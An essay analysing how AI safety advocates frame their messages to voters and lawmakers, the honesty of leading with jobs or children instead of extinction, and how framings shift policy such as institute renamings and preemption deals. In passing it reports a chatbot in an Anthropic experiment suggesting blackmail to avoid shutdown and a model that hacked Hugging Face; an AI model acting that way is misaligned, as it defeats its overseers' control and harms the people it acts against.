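Lobbyists often approach lawmakers with evidence about voters. In January and February 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In both polls 81% preferred guardrails on AI, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation. A nervous candidate can take these figures as reassurance that supporting some rules is safe. But since the alternative was no regulation, the polls don't show whether voters would reward the candidate for that support or back any particular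 bill.

The institute says it exists to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, but its announcement of the polls emphasized guardrails and keeping AI away from America's enemies. This emphasis is evidence of what experienced lobbyists think politicians want to hear, and it matches the institute's finding that Republicans are receptive to export controls.

Other advocates warn politicians directly about loss of control. Transformer quotes from a meeting between Bernie Sanders and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Sanders asked the group's president, Nate Soares, whether he thought AI was "moving out of control", and Soares replied, "It's moving in that direction." About six months later Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The warning may have influenced him, but he was already hostile to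 AI companies because of their effect on workers. A direct warning therefore needn't put off a politician on the left, but we can't tell from this case how a Republican would react.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money behind the rival camps has polarized policymakers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Hickok says they now see AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. This is one observer's impression, and Hickok's organization wants civil rights to get more attention. Some policymakers also don't fit this split, including the Utah Republicans who backed a frontier safety bill until the White House objected.

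Counts of meetings and signatures can make a message look more successful than it was. Suppose a group asks 400 lawmakers for a meeting, 80 agree and 40 sign its statement. It can truthfully report that half of the lawmakers it briefed signed, but they were only 10% of those it approached, and the ones who agreed to meet were probably more sympathetic from the start. Politicians are also polite to visitors, and signing a general statement carries little political risk. Sponsoring a bill or voting against their own party's leaders is much stronger evidence that an argument persuaded them. To compare framings, a group would also have to vary what it says in meetings and record the results by party.

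### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

More systematic evidence on officials comes from local government, though it predates most of the current debate. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 about a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

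Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic ones, so the partisan gap fell from 32 points to 16. Republicans moved further partly because fewer of them supported regulation to begin with. Their gain equals 44% of those who had not supported regulation in 2022, compared with 36% for Democrats, so by that measure the two parties responded fairly similarly. Hatz and colleagues can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, but a lobbyist's message is unlikely to have shifted Republican officials across the country by 25 points in a year.

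Republican and Democratic officials had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. Voters showed much the same pattern in the Annenberg survey of summer 2026. In 2023, when Pew found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats, Republican local officials were still less likely than Democratic ones to want regulation. An advocate who convinces a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore still have to persuade them to support regulation.

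The officials strongly supported retraining (76%), and 58% opposed a universal basic income, much as both Trump and Harris voters preferred new jobs to direct payments in Blue Rose's polling. The harm the officials most often expected was increased surveillance (83%), and about 80% wanted stricter data privacy rules. Surveillance wasn't among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but it may be worth testing in future messages, especially those aimed at people who distrust both government and large companies.

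These results may not apply to Congress. Most of the officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. They also faced no presidential pressure on the issue, whereas a senator in 2027 will know where Trump stands and may face pressure from him as well as from voters.

### Creators who warn about extinction

Online creators provide the strongest practical evidence that a frightening message can attract an audience. In spring 2026, about a dozen creators completed the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, California. During the program, 60% of their content had to be about AI's impact on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

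ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, found that it reached far more people by paying established creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the series *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. One of the videos it backed was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

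Most of that difference reflects the creators' existing audiences, not ControlAI's argument. A popular creator can also deliver a warning without believing all of it. Hank Green, whose channel made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, though he took a range of views seriously. Viewers may trust him more because he isn't an activist, or they may take the danger less seriously if they learn what he thinks.

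Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described something closer to a comparison of messages. His video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, did badly at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The video itself stayed the same, so the new title is the most likely explanation. But a creator who tried the same change and failed would have had little reason to mention it on stage, and YouTube's recommendations could have amplified a small initial gain.

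Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, practices his message on strangers in bars and airports. He told the fellows to avoid technical terms and says that telling people "I think we might all die" makes them want to hear more. These strangers aren't a random sample, and curiosity about a dramatic remark is easy to mistake for agreement. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, instead talks mainly about work and jobs to her TikTok audience, which is about 70% women.

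None of these accounts covers whether viewers were Republicans or Democrats, or what they thought afterward. They show that death attracts attention, but not that it builds support for a law in either party.

### A guide for candidates

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology's effects on society, recommends five subjects in its campaign guide *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*: giving the public a say over AI, protecting jobs, holding companies responsible for harm, protecting children, and making companies be open about dangerous systems. For each, the guide suggests phrases to use with voters and policies to support.

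The guide never mentions extinction. Its explanation of the fifth subject warns of "catastrophic scenarios", but the phrases it offers candidates there are about companies that "grade their own homework", employees who are afraid to speak out, and cars that must have brakes and airbags. The guide uses these to argue for mandatory testing before release, which people worried about loss of control often want too. A candidate can therefore ask for testing without defending a forecast about superintelligence.

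Some of the guide's wording seems designed for people who distrust regulators. One suggested line is that Americans "don't need vast, complicated regulation for AI", only clear steps to prevent harm and accountability for companies that fail to take them. Conservatives in the Engagious dial tests also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". But the guide gives the same phrases to candidates of both parties, in line with the research on parallel persuasion. It also tells them that Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI in daily life, which was true in 2025 but is doubtful given the 2026 polls.

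The guide doesn't report testing its phrases, so it is evidence only of what one advocacy group considers persuasive. If a candidate used the guide and won, that wouldn't show the phrases worked, for the same reasons the other election results are hard to interpret.

### Where practice and the surveys disagree

Candidates' emphasis on jobs and children matches the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but this does little to confirm the ranking independently, because campaigns use polls to choose their subjects. The Center for Humane Technology, for instance, cites surveys to justify its five subjects. If the surveys overstate how much people care about jobs, campaigns that rely on them will repeat the error.

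The MaxDiff survey of October 2025 included no message about data centers, but their effect on electricity bills and neighborhoods became a leading campaign issue in 2026. Data centers give voters a specific target, which may be why campaigners won their clearest victories on this issue.

The evidence conflicts most over extinction, which ranks last in surveys about what would make people act but attracts millions of views online. Online views reflect attention, an earlier stage of persuasion than the judgment reflected in survey rankings. Someone may click on a video with a title about murder but still find job losses a better reason to call a senator. A video that opens with the danger and ends with a familiar harm and a specific request might both attract viewers and persuade them to act, though it could also lose those who came for the danger.

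Polls find that large majorities want AI rules, yet Public First, a group created to win those rules, often paid for ads about something else. That would be good evidence that support for safeguards seldom decides how people vote if the group had tested messages about AI and found them weaker. If it never tested them, it may have chosen other topics only because its consultants were cautious.

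## Whether leading with the best-tested framing misleads people

A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks only about jobs or children can mislead people without saying anything false, because listeners usually assume that the first reason someone gives is their main one. Listeners may then have a false belief about what the campaign is for and what it will do with their support.

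### Four tests

Four questions help to show whether a message distorts the concern behind it:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Does the speaker hold it as a reason? It needn't be the main reason, but it should count in favor of the proposal even if AI posed no risk of extinction.
3. Does the speaker state the size of the harm fairly?
4. Would the proposal address both the harm the speaker talks about and the one that worries the speaker most?

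Two hypothetical groups both worry mainly about extinction. The first hands out a leaflet about children. It says that at least seven families have sued OpenAI over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, as EPIC reported in March 2026. The group asks for a law requiring independent tests, before release, of how a model treats minors and whether it resists being shut down. The staff would want the test on minors even if they had no fear of models resisting shutdown.

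The second group runs an ad about jobs. In it, the group cites the 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, then asks viewers whether they will be next. The group uses the same ad to call for tests of whether models can help make bioweapons. In private, its staff look forward to automation as long as it is safe.

| Test | Leaflet about children | Ad about jobs |
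| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Yes, the families did sue | Yes, the figure is accurate |
| Held as a reason | Yes | No, the staff welcome automation |
| Size stated fairly | Yes, it gives a number and doesn't generalize | No, it applies a figure about some young workers to everyone |
| Remedy fits both concerns | Yes, the law covers both | No, a bioweapons test saves nobody's job |

The ad misleads people even though none of its sentences is false. The group could correct the size of the claim and add a proposal to help displaced workers, but rewriting the ad would not make the staff care about job losses. The group would do better to choose a harm that does worry the staff.

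Real campaigns are harder to judge. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, launched an ad in Tennessee in February supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for a national AI framework. A law on how online platforms treat minors could address the stated concern and do nothing about frontier models. But the ad may also have been meant to help an ally who would later vote for other safeguards. When a group supports a politician, the fourth test has to cover everything that politician is likely to do, and outsiders can only guess what that is.

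### The argument for candor

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably object even to the leaflet, because it omits what worries the group most. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people who fear superintelligence should say so plainly, and that many of them talk to officials about something milder instead. One example is the remark that everyone can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists can say this candidly, but it is evasive if the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. Soares also criticizes people who privately consider the danger substantial but tell audiences to care "even if" the chance is very small. They fail the test of size because they understate the harm.

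Soares's reasons are mostly practical. Talking about a milder topic takes up time the speaker could have spent on the real one. It confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and it can turn people who agree about superintelligence into opponents if they dislike the milder rule. He also thinks listeners can often tell when someone is being "fishy".

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. By his description, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped draft it concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson from how Republicans talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the country behind China, and J.D. Vance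 said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Neither seemed to think human survival was at issue, and Soares asks why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose annual reports. He concedes that he and his friend each read the episode as support for what they already believed.

Soares has better evidence from the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one declined for lack of time. This suggests that a blunt warning needn't repel people in a field where advocates often prefer milder language. But the group was very small, and its members were responding to a book-length argument, which few voters will read. Famous people the two contacted without an introduction rarely replied. Most elected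 officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. Soares was also asking readers to preorder the book, so he had a reason to present its reception favorably.

The main skeptic in the comments, who posts as Buck, argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, so they were partly arguing about different goals. Buck also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, while Soares gave some of the credit to people who had spent years warning them bluntly.

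Another commenter pointed out that people who speak candidly won't all give the same message. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% but thinks a badly designed halt would make things worse can't honestly tell an official that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". The commenter compared such calls to those of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without saying what should replace it.

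The most useful reply came from someone at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The commenter once thought that people who joined for any reason would eventually come to share the concern about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI tried this with artists, getting its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, but got no response. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The commenter now wants extinction at the center of everything PauseAI does. This is good evidence that borrowing another group's cause can fail, but the topic was copyright, not jobs or children, and artists may have ignored the material because they didn't know PauseAI.

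A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who promotes public outreach on AI risk, offers weak support for candor. One hundred people each read one of four short explanations of catastrophic risk, and 79% said they had become more concerned. But 20 participants were Wilson's friends and family, the study had no control group, and the survey asked people directly whether they had changed their minds, a method that Graham and Coppock found exaggerates change. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, though the differences between the four texts could have been due to chance.

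### The argument for starting with concrete harms

In the 2026 post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder new to AI safety accepts that catastrophic risk matters but argues that the public won't organize around it. The founder wants campaigners to begin with harms people can see, build pressure on politicians, and let experts turn that pressure into rules.

The post relies heavily on a randomized trial by Social Change Lab, probably the British study that Andrew Ng criticizes. The trial had 3,467 British adults read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. The index seems to be scaled so that the strongest harm gets 100. If so, extinction did much worse than environmental harm but may still have had a meaningful effect. The result also complicates the advice to lead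 with jobs, which came first in the American ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues.

Besides surveys, the author compares turnout at a protest with signatures on a petition. About 300 people attended PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The numbers aren't directly comparable because signing a petition takes far less time than marching. The petitioners were also trying to stop a single building, while the marchers were asking governments to restrain a whole industry.

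The case for starting with concrete harms depends on the fourth test. The author argues that the measures for dealing with these harms, such as testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, overlap with what frontier models need, but calls the overlap "unproven". If it is small, a campaign could succeed on its stated concern and do little about the underlying one.

One reader replied that extinction risk was massively overblown but smaller harms were a serious concern, and that most people they knew agreed. This reader would join a movement about harms that are "plainly visible right now" but not one focused only on extinction. The comment supports the post's claim that concrete harms attract more people. But people like this reader would feel cheated if the movement's leaders cared mainly about extinction and kept quiet about it. To recruit them honestly, a campaign has to keep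 working on the harms that brought them in.

### The charge of opportunism

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng objects to campaigners using message testing to choose their topics. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But he looks at whether a group's position is consistent or changes with whatever seems likely to sway people at the time. He accuses large AI companies of a similar tactic, saying they call AI dangerous in order to block open-source competitors.

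Ng also argues that a message can do harm whatever the speaker's motive, because people act on the dangers they hear about. He says oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, which led to greater use of other fuels and millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage from data centers. If he is right, an advocate who repeats that exaggeration to slow down frontier AI fails the test of size and may leave voters with a lasting false belief about energy. Ng isn't a neutral observer, since he supports preemption, but his argument doesn't depend on his position.

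The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt made an earlier version of the charge. The newsletter Ben's Bites, which summarized her case and warned that it was following her point of view, said two safety groups had tested wording by age, gender and politics. They reportedly found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. This is a weaker example of opportunism, because both phrases were meant to convey the groups' actual fear of extinction, just as doctors can sincerely recommend a vaccine while testing which leaflet persuades more people to get it.

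The charge is stronger when test results determine which harms a group claims to care about. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend changing the subject partly because messages about existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". But they published that reasoning under their own names, so anyone can check it against what their organizations later do. A group that campaigned on jobs in 2026 and dropped workers as soon as another topic tested better would prove Ng right.

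### What happens when people learn the motive

None of the studies above told people that a campaign about children or jobs came from a group worried mainly about extinction. Research on related kinds of disclosure suggests that learning about a motive can reduce support, sometimes sharply.

Disclosing a motive at the start can make a message less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy with a chatbot working for a campaign. Some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others also read that it intended to persuade them and how it would do so. The added information reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3) and made people think less of the campaign. The reduction didn't depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand. But admitting that a chatbot is trying to persuade people is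 different from admitting that its sponsor has another motive, and people may already expect a human campaigner to try to persuade them.

People may react worse if they discover afterward that a message's source was hidden. PRWatch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"* describes an experiment on front groups, which are organizations with public-spirited names that companies secretly fund. Participants became more distrustful when they learned who was behind the messages they had received. The researchers concluded that exposure "backfires" against both the group and its sponsor.

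People can also react to a sponsor when the proposal hasn't changed. Researchers writing in Salon (2026) varied the name of the political committee behind a law. An environmental proposal, for example, might come from "Save the Earth" or "Americans for Oil". Support among people who had favored a law dropped sharply when the sponsor's name suggested the opposite politics, even though they could read the text. The drop would probably be smaller if a group worried about extinction sponsored a proposal to protect children, because such a group doesn't signal hostility to children in the way an oil group signals hostility to environmental law.

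The closest real case is the California children's coalition that OpenAI funded without some of its supporters knowing. The coalition's emails to child safety groups did not mention OpenAI, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out, according to Gizmodo. At least two groups withdrew, although the coalition's priorities were "vague but fairly uncontroversial", according to a San Francisco Standard report summarized in Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering the company's role, Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. These people objected to a company helping to write rules for its own products. They might be more forgiving of a nonprofit with no money at stake, but the case shows that allies can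 leave over a hidden backer even when they have few objections to the policy.

Safety groups have already faced a milder version of this criticism. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs while listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. Its Democratic super PAC is called Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican one is called Defending Our Values. Transformer is generally sympathetic to AI safety, so opponents aren't the only ones criticizing the secrecy. There is no evidence that the story lost the group any votes.

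Even as a tactic, silence about a group's motive works only if the motive is unlikely enough to be discovered. Suppose a group would lose 7 points of support by explaining its motive at the start, but 20 points if the motive were exposed later. The expected loss from silence is 20 points times the chance of exposure, so silence loses less support only if that chance is below 35%. Many safety groups have written publicly about extinction for years, and critics such as Ng and Weiss-Blatt are already looking for a mismatch. Exposure could also reduce support for other groups that had been open from the start.

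### Choosing an order or hiding a topic

A speaker who opens with children and reaches loss of control ten minutes later isn't hiding anything. The Engagious script, for example, moved from present harms to future ones. PauseAI did something similar when it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. The broken promise prompted the protest, but the protesters used signs, speeches and even a comic sketch to present extinction as a major reason to care about it.

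A group is hiding its concern if it denies or dodges it when someone asks, or if it tells people only after they have committed. How much it needs to disclose without being asked depends on what it wants from them. Someone who signs a petition for a particular testing law can read what the law would do without knowing what the organizers fear. A donor or volunteer is trusting the organization with decisions it hasn't made yet, such as whether to trade a children's bill for a rule on frontier models, and so needs to know which of the two the leaders would give up first.

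Advocates can be open about this even if their audience disagrees. Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, offering to explain why, and adding that until then "we can work together in areas where our interests overlap".

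## How a framing changes the policies that are demanded

Policy drift occurs when a movement's demands change because of the framings and allies it adopted to win support. It can happen even if every message is honest, because people who join a campaign over one harm usually want a remedy for that harm. The record so far is mixed. In 2025, Britain and the United States both narrowed the purpose of their AI safety institutes to focus on security, though both institutes kept testing frontier models. But in 2026 the White House offered Congress child protection laws in exchange for blocking state AI rules, a trade that could leave frontier models with less regulation than before.

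### From an ally to a law

Suppose a group fears that humans will lose control of AI, but campaigns on chatbots that harm children. Parents' organizations join, and they want age checks and a right to sue. Legislators who want the parents' support write those two measures into a bill. The group's own request, for tests of whether a model can evade human control, may survive in full, shrink to a weak clause or disappear. The group will then struggle to oppose the bill, because its allies would feel betrayed.

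Whether the alliance was worth it depends on two quantities:

expected benefit = chance that the law passes × share of the risk it removes

In a hypothetical example, a bill devoted to loss of control might have a 10% chance of passing and remove 20% of the risk if it passed, for an expected reduction of 2%. A version changed to win allies might have a 40% chance of passing, and would be better only if it removed more than 5% of the risk. A children's bill that also requires tests for evading control might remove that much, but one limited to age checks would not. This calculation ignores the effect on later laws. A first law can make a second one easier to pass by creating an agency with the right staff, or harder by convincing voters that the government has dealt with AI.

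The table lists the remedies each framing most naturally suggests. The last column covers only loss of control, and many of these remedies are worthwhile for other reasons.

| Framing | Remedies it suggests | Effect on the risk of losing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security | Export controls, protection against theft, tests for hacking and weapons abilities | Partial. Export controls limit who can build powerful models but don't make American ones controllable |
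| Children | Age limits, parental consent, a right to sue | Almost none from age limits, some from liability |
| Jobs | Retraining, taxes on AI companies, disclosure of AI layoffs | Almost none, unless taxes are high enough to slow development |
| Human dignity | Bans on legal personhood for AI, decisions reserved for people | Small |
| Local costs of data centers | Local bans, a national moratorium | Almost none from a local ban. A national one could slow development |
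| Loss of control | Tests for evading control, incident reporting, shutdown powers | Direct, if the tests and shutdown powers work |
| Extinction | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Potentially the largest, if other countries comply |

The national security framing comes closest of the first five, because an agency that tests a model for hacking ability already has most of the access and expertise it needs to test whether the model resists shutdown. A ban on AI personhood would stop a system from owning a company in its own name, which might make it slightly harder for the system to gather resources, though it wouldn't need legal rights to break into a server.

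### Two institutes with new names

On February 14, 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said in a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They gave the institute a new criminal misuse team and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change".

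Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He wrote that other programs in his department were dealing with bias, and that the government had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The AI Security Institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, including whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. After the renaming, its alignment team described its focus as AI systems that act outside human control in ways that could cause egregious harm. The institute therefore still covers the concerns of people worried about loss of control, but no longer those of people worried about bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections to this change, including from the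 Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

The American institute changed more. On June 3, 2025, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

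That list doesn't include loss of control, although the words "such as" allow for risks it doesn't name. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. A year later, an American company's model hacked Hugging Face, so the omission matters more now than it seemed to in 2025.

Some advocates were untroubled by the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". On testing, events have largely supported that view. In May 2026 the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements that let the government evaluate models before public release. NIST had renegotiated earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's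 directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents the expansion of testing as part of a White House turn toward safety.

The center now has a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The tasks on its NIST page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

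More serious changes have taken place without any new name or remit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If the center found a model that evaded control, the public might never hear about it. Two former officials told the reporter that the center's staff now informally report to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but has not made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

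Governments made both renaming decisions, each after a change of party in power, and campaigners' demands may not have changed at all, so neither is a clear case of policy drift. The British case shows that officials can adopt a security framing and keep working on loss of control. The American case is a warning that security testing can continue while the testers lose their independence.

### Child protection in exchange for preemption

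Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to attach preemption to must-pass bills. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Preemption is unpopular by itself. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, only 16% of voters (20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats) would bar states from regulating AI. Supporters of preemption therefore have good reason to pair it with something voters like.

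Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House offered such a trade in June 2026. Congress would block state AI laws and in return pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Free speech groups objected.

Other proposals would set rules for frontier models instead. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, appeared on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft with much stronger powers.

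| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add | Bearing on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Their AI laws | Child online safety rules, age verification, limits on digital replicas | Negative if it overrides state rules on frontier models |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of four frontier companies twice a year | Depends on what the auditors check |
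| Senate draft, September 2026 | Their AI laws | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Positive if the government uses the power |

A federal law that preempts state laws can still serve the original concern. An advocate worried about loss of control might sensibly give up New York's RAISE Act in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models, since a model released in any state can cause harm in all of them. Giving it up for age verification would be a bad trade, because checking a user's age does nothing to control the model.

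A bill can also cover the right subject but do too little about it. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Voters might accept some of these deals. Half of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute combines these groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the first group and the 16% who would bar states entirely also add up to 66% who seem willing to end state authority once Congress acts. Respondents weren't asked what the law would have to contain, so the poll doesn't show whether a child protection law would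 be enough for them.

Politicians who oppose one version of preemption may also accept another if it offers enough in return. Anton Leicht's 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits Senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon with channeling the public opposition that led 99 senators to strike down a moratorium on state AI laws. Within months, Blackburn released her own federal AI proposal, whose full name includes the goal of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Her two positions are consistent if she objected mainly to blocking state laws without replacing them.

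The trade came from an administration that wanted to preempt state laws and knew that child protection was popular. Child advocates did not cause this problem on their own, and some, such as the Institute for Family Studies, oppose preemption. Campaigners who use the child protection framing can prepare for such offers by agreeing with their allies beforehand on which state laws a federal bill must leave alone.

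### What opponents of data centers would settle for

Where opponents of data centers won ballot measures in November 2026, voters chose to keep the buildings out of their area. That does little about loss of control over AI, because the company can build somewhere else. A town council also has no practical way to make a developer test its models, so a local campaign can win completely without affecting the wider problem.

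The AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that some of this opposition is really about AI. The institute asked voters to choose between a local ban and a data center with no AI-specific rules. A second question kept the wording of the ban but added guardrails to the data center, and a third left out the ban.

| First option, against second option | First | Second | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
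| Ban local data centers, against allowing them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban local data centers, against allowing them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Allow them with AI guardrails, against allowing them with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 21% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of 1,007. The guardrails were rules for the AI systems in the data center, covering safety, security, openness, extreme risks and jobs (for example, through retraining). As described, none of them concerned electricity bills, water or noise. So about a third of the people who wanted a ban (19 of 57 points) seem to have been willing to accept the data center if its AI followed rules.

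The result can't show which guardrail persuaded people to switch. Retraining might have persuaded most of them, while protection from extreme risks persuaded hardly anyone. People may also have taken the long list of guardrails as a sign that somebody responsible would be in charge.

The institute found that 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose the ban over a data center with no AI rules. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data center with guardrails. Those figures must come from the question that left out the ban, since only 47% of all voters chose guardrails when a ban was also an option. They don't show that most people in either party would give up a ban for guardrails.

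An advocate who joins forces with data center opponents should expect most of them to keep wanting the ban, since two people did not switch to guardrails for every one who did. A national moratorium that lasts until Congress passes safeguards, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders wants, is an attempt to hold both groups together. It gives data center opponents an immediate halt and advocates of AI rules something to bargain with. But the coalition could split as soon as Congress offered the safeguards, because many of the opponents would still not want data centers built.

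### The theory that narrow rules lead to wider ones

Trippenbach and colleagues offer the most developed argument that campaigns on present-day harms can also reduce catastrophic risk. They start from the finding that people don't see AI as a single issue. Worries about work, children, relationships and misinformation can add up to what they call "policy demand", in which lawmakers hear from so many groups that they have to act. They compare this to environmental policy, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate concerns and merged into one lasting agenda. They describe the comparison as a heuristic rather than a prediction.

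The choice of remedy is crucial. After a teenager's suicide, lawmakers could require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability for harm, and pass transparency rules that protect whistleblowers. Each of these measures could also apply to catastrophic risks, and agencies would gain staff and experience they could later use on less familiar dangers.

Of the four measures, whistleblower protection would carry over best, since an employee who knows about a hidden danger can report it whether it concerns suicide or sabotage, provided the law doesn't limit which dangers count. Tests and audits would carry over only if they also checked for dangerous abilities. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but it is a weaker deterrent against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue.

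Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the process could stall at "age restrictions on chatbots or symbolic bans". They add that parental controls and content warnings could pacify the public without giving any agency new capacity, and that the industry could fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic. To avoid this, they argue, campaigners must present each harm as evidence that AI needs wider rules, and keep pushing after the first success.

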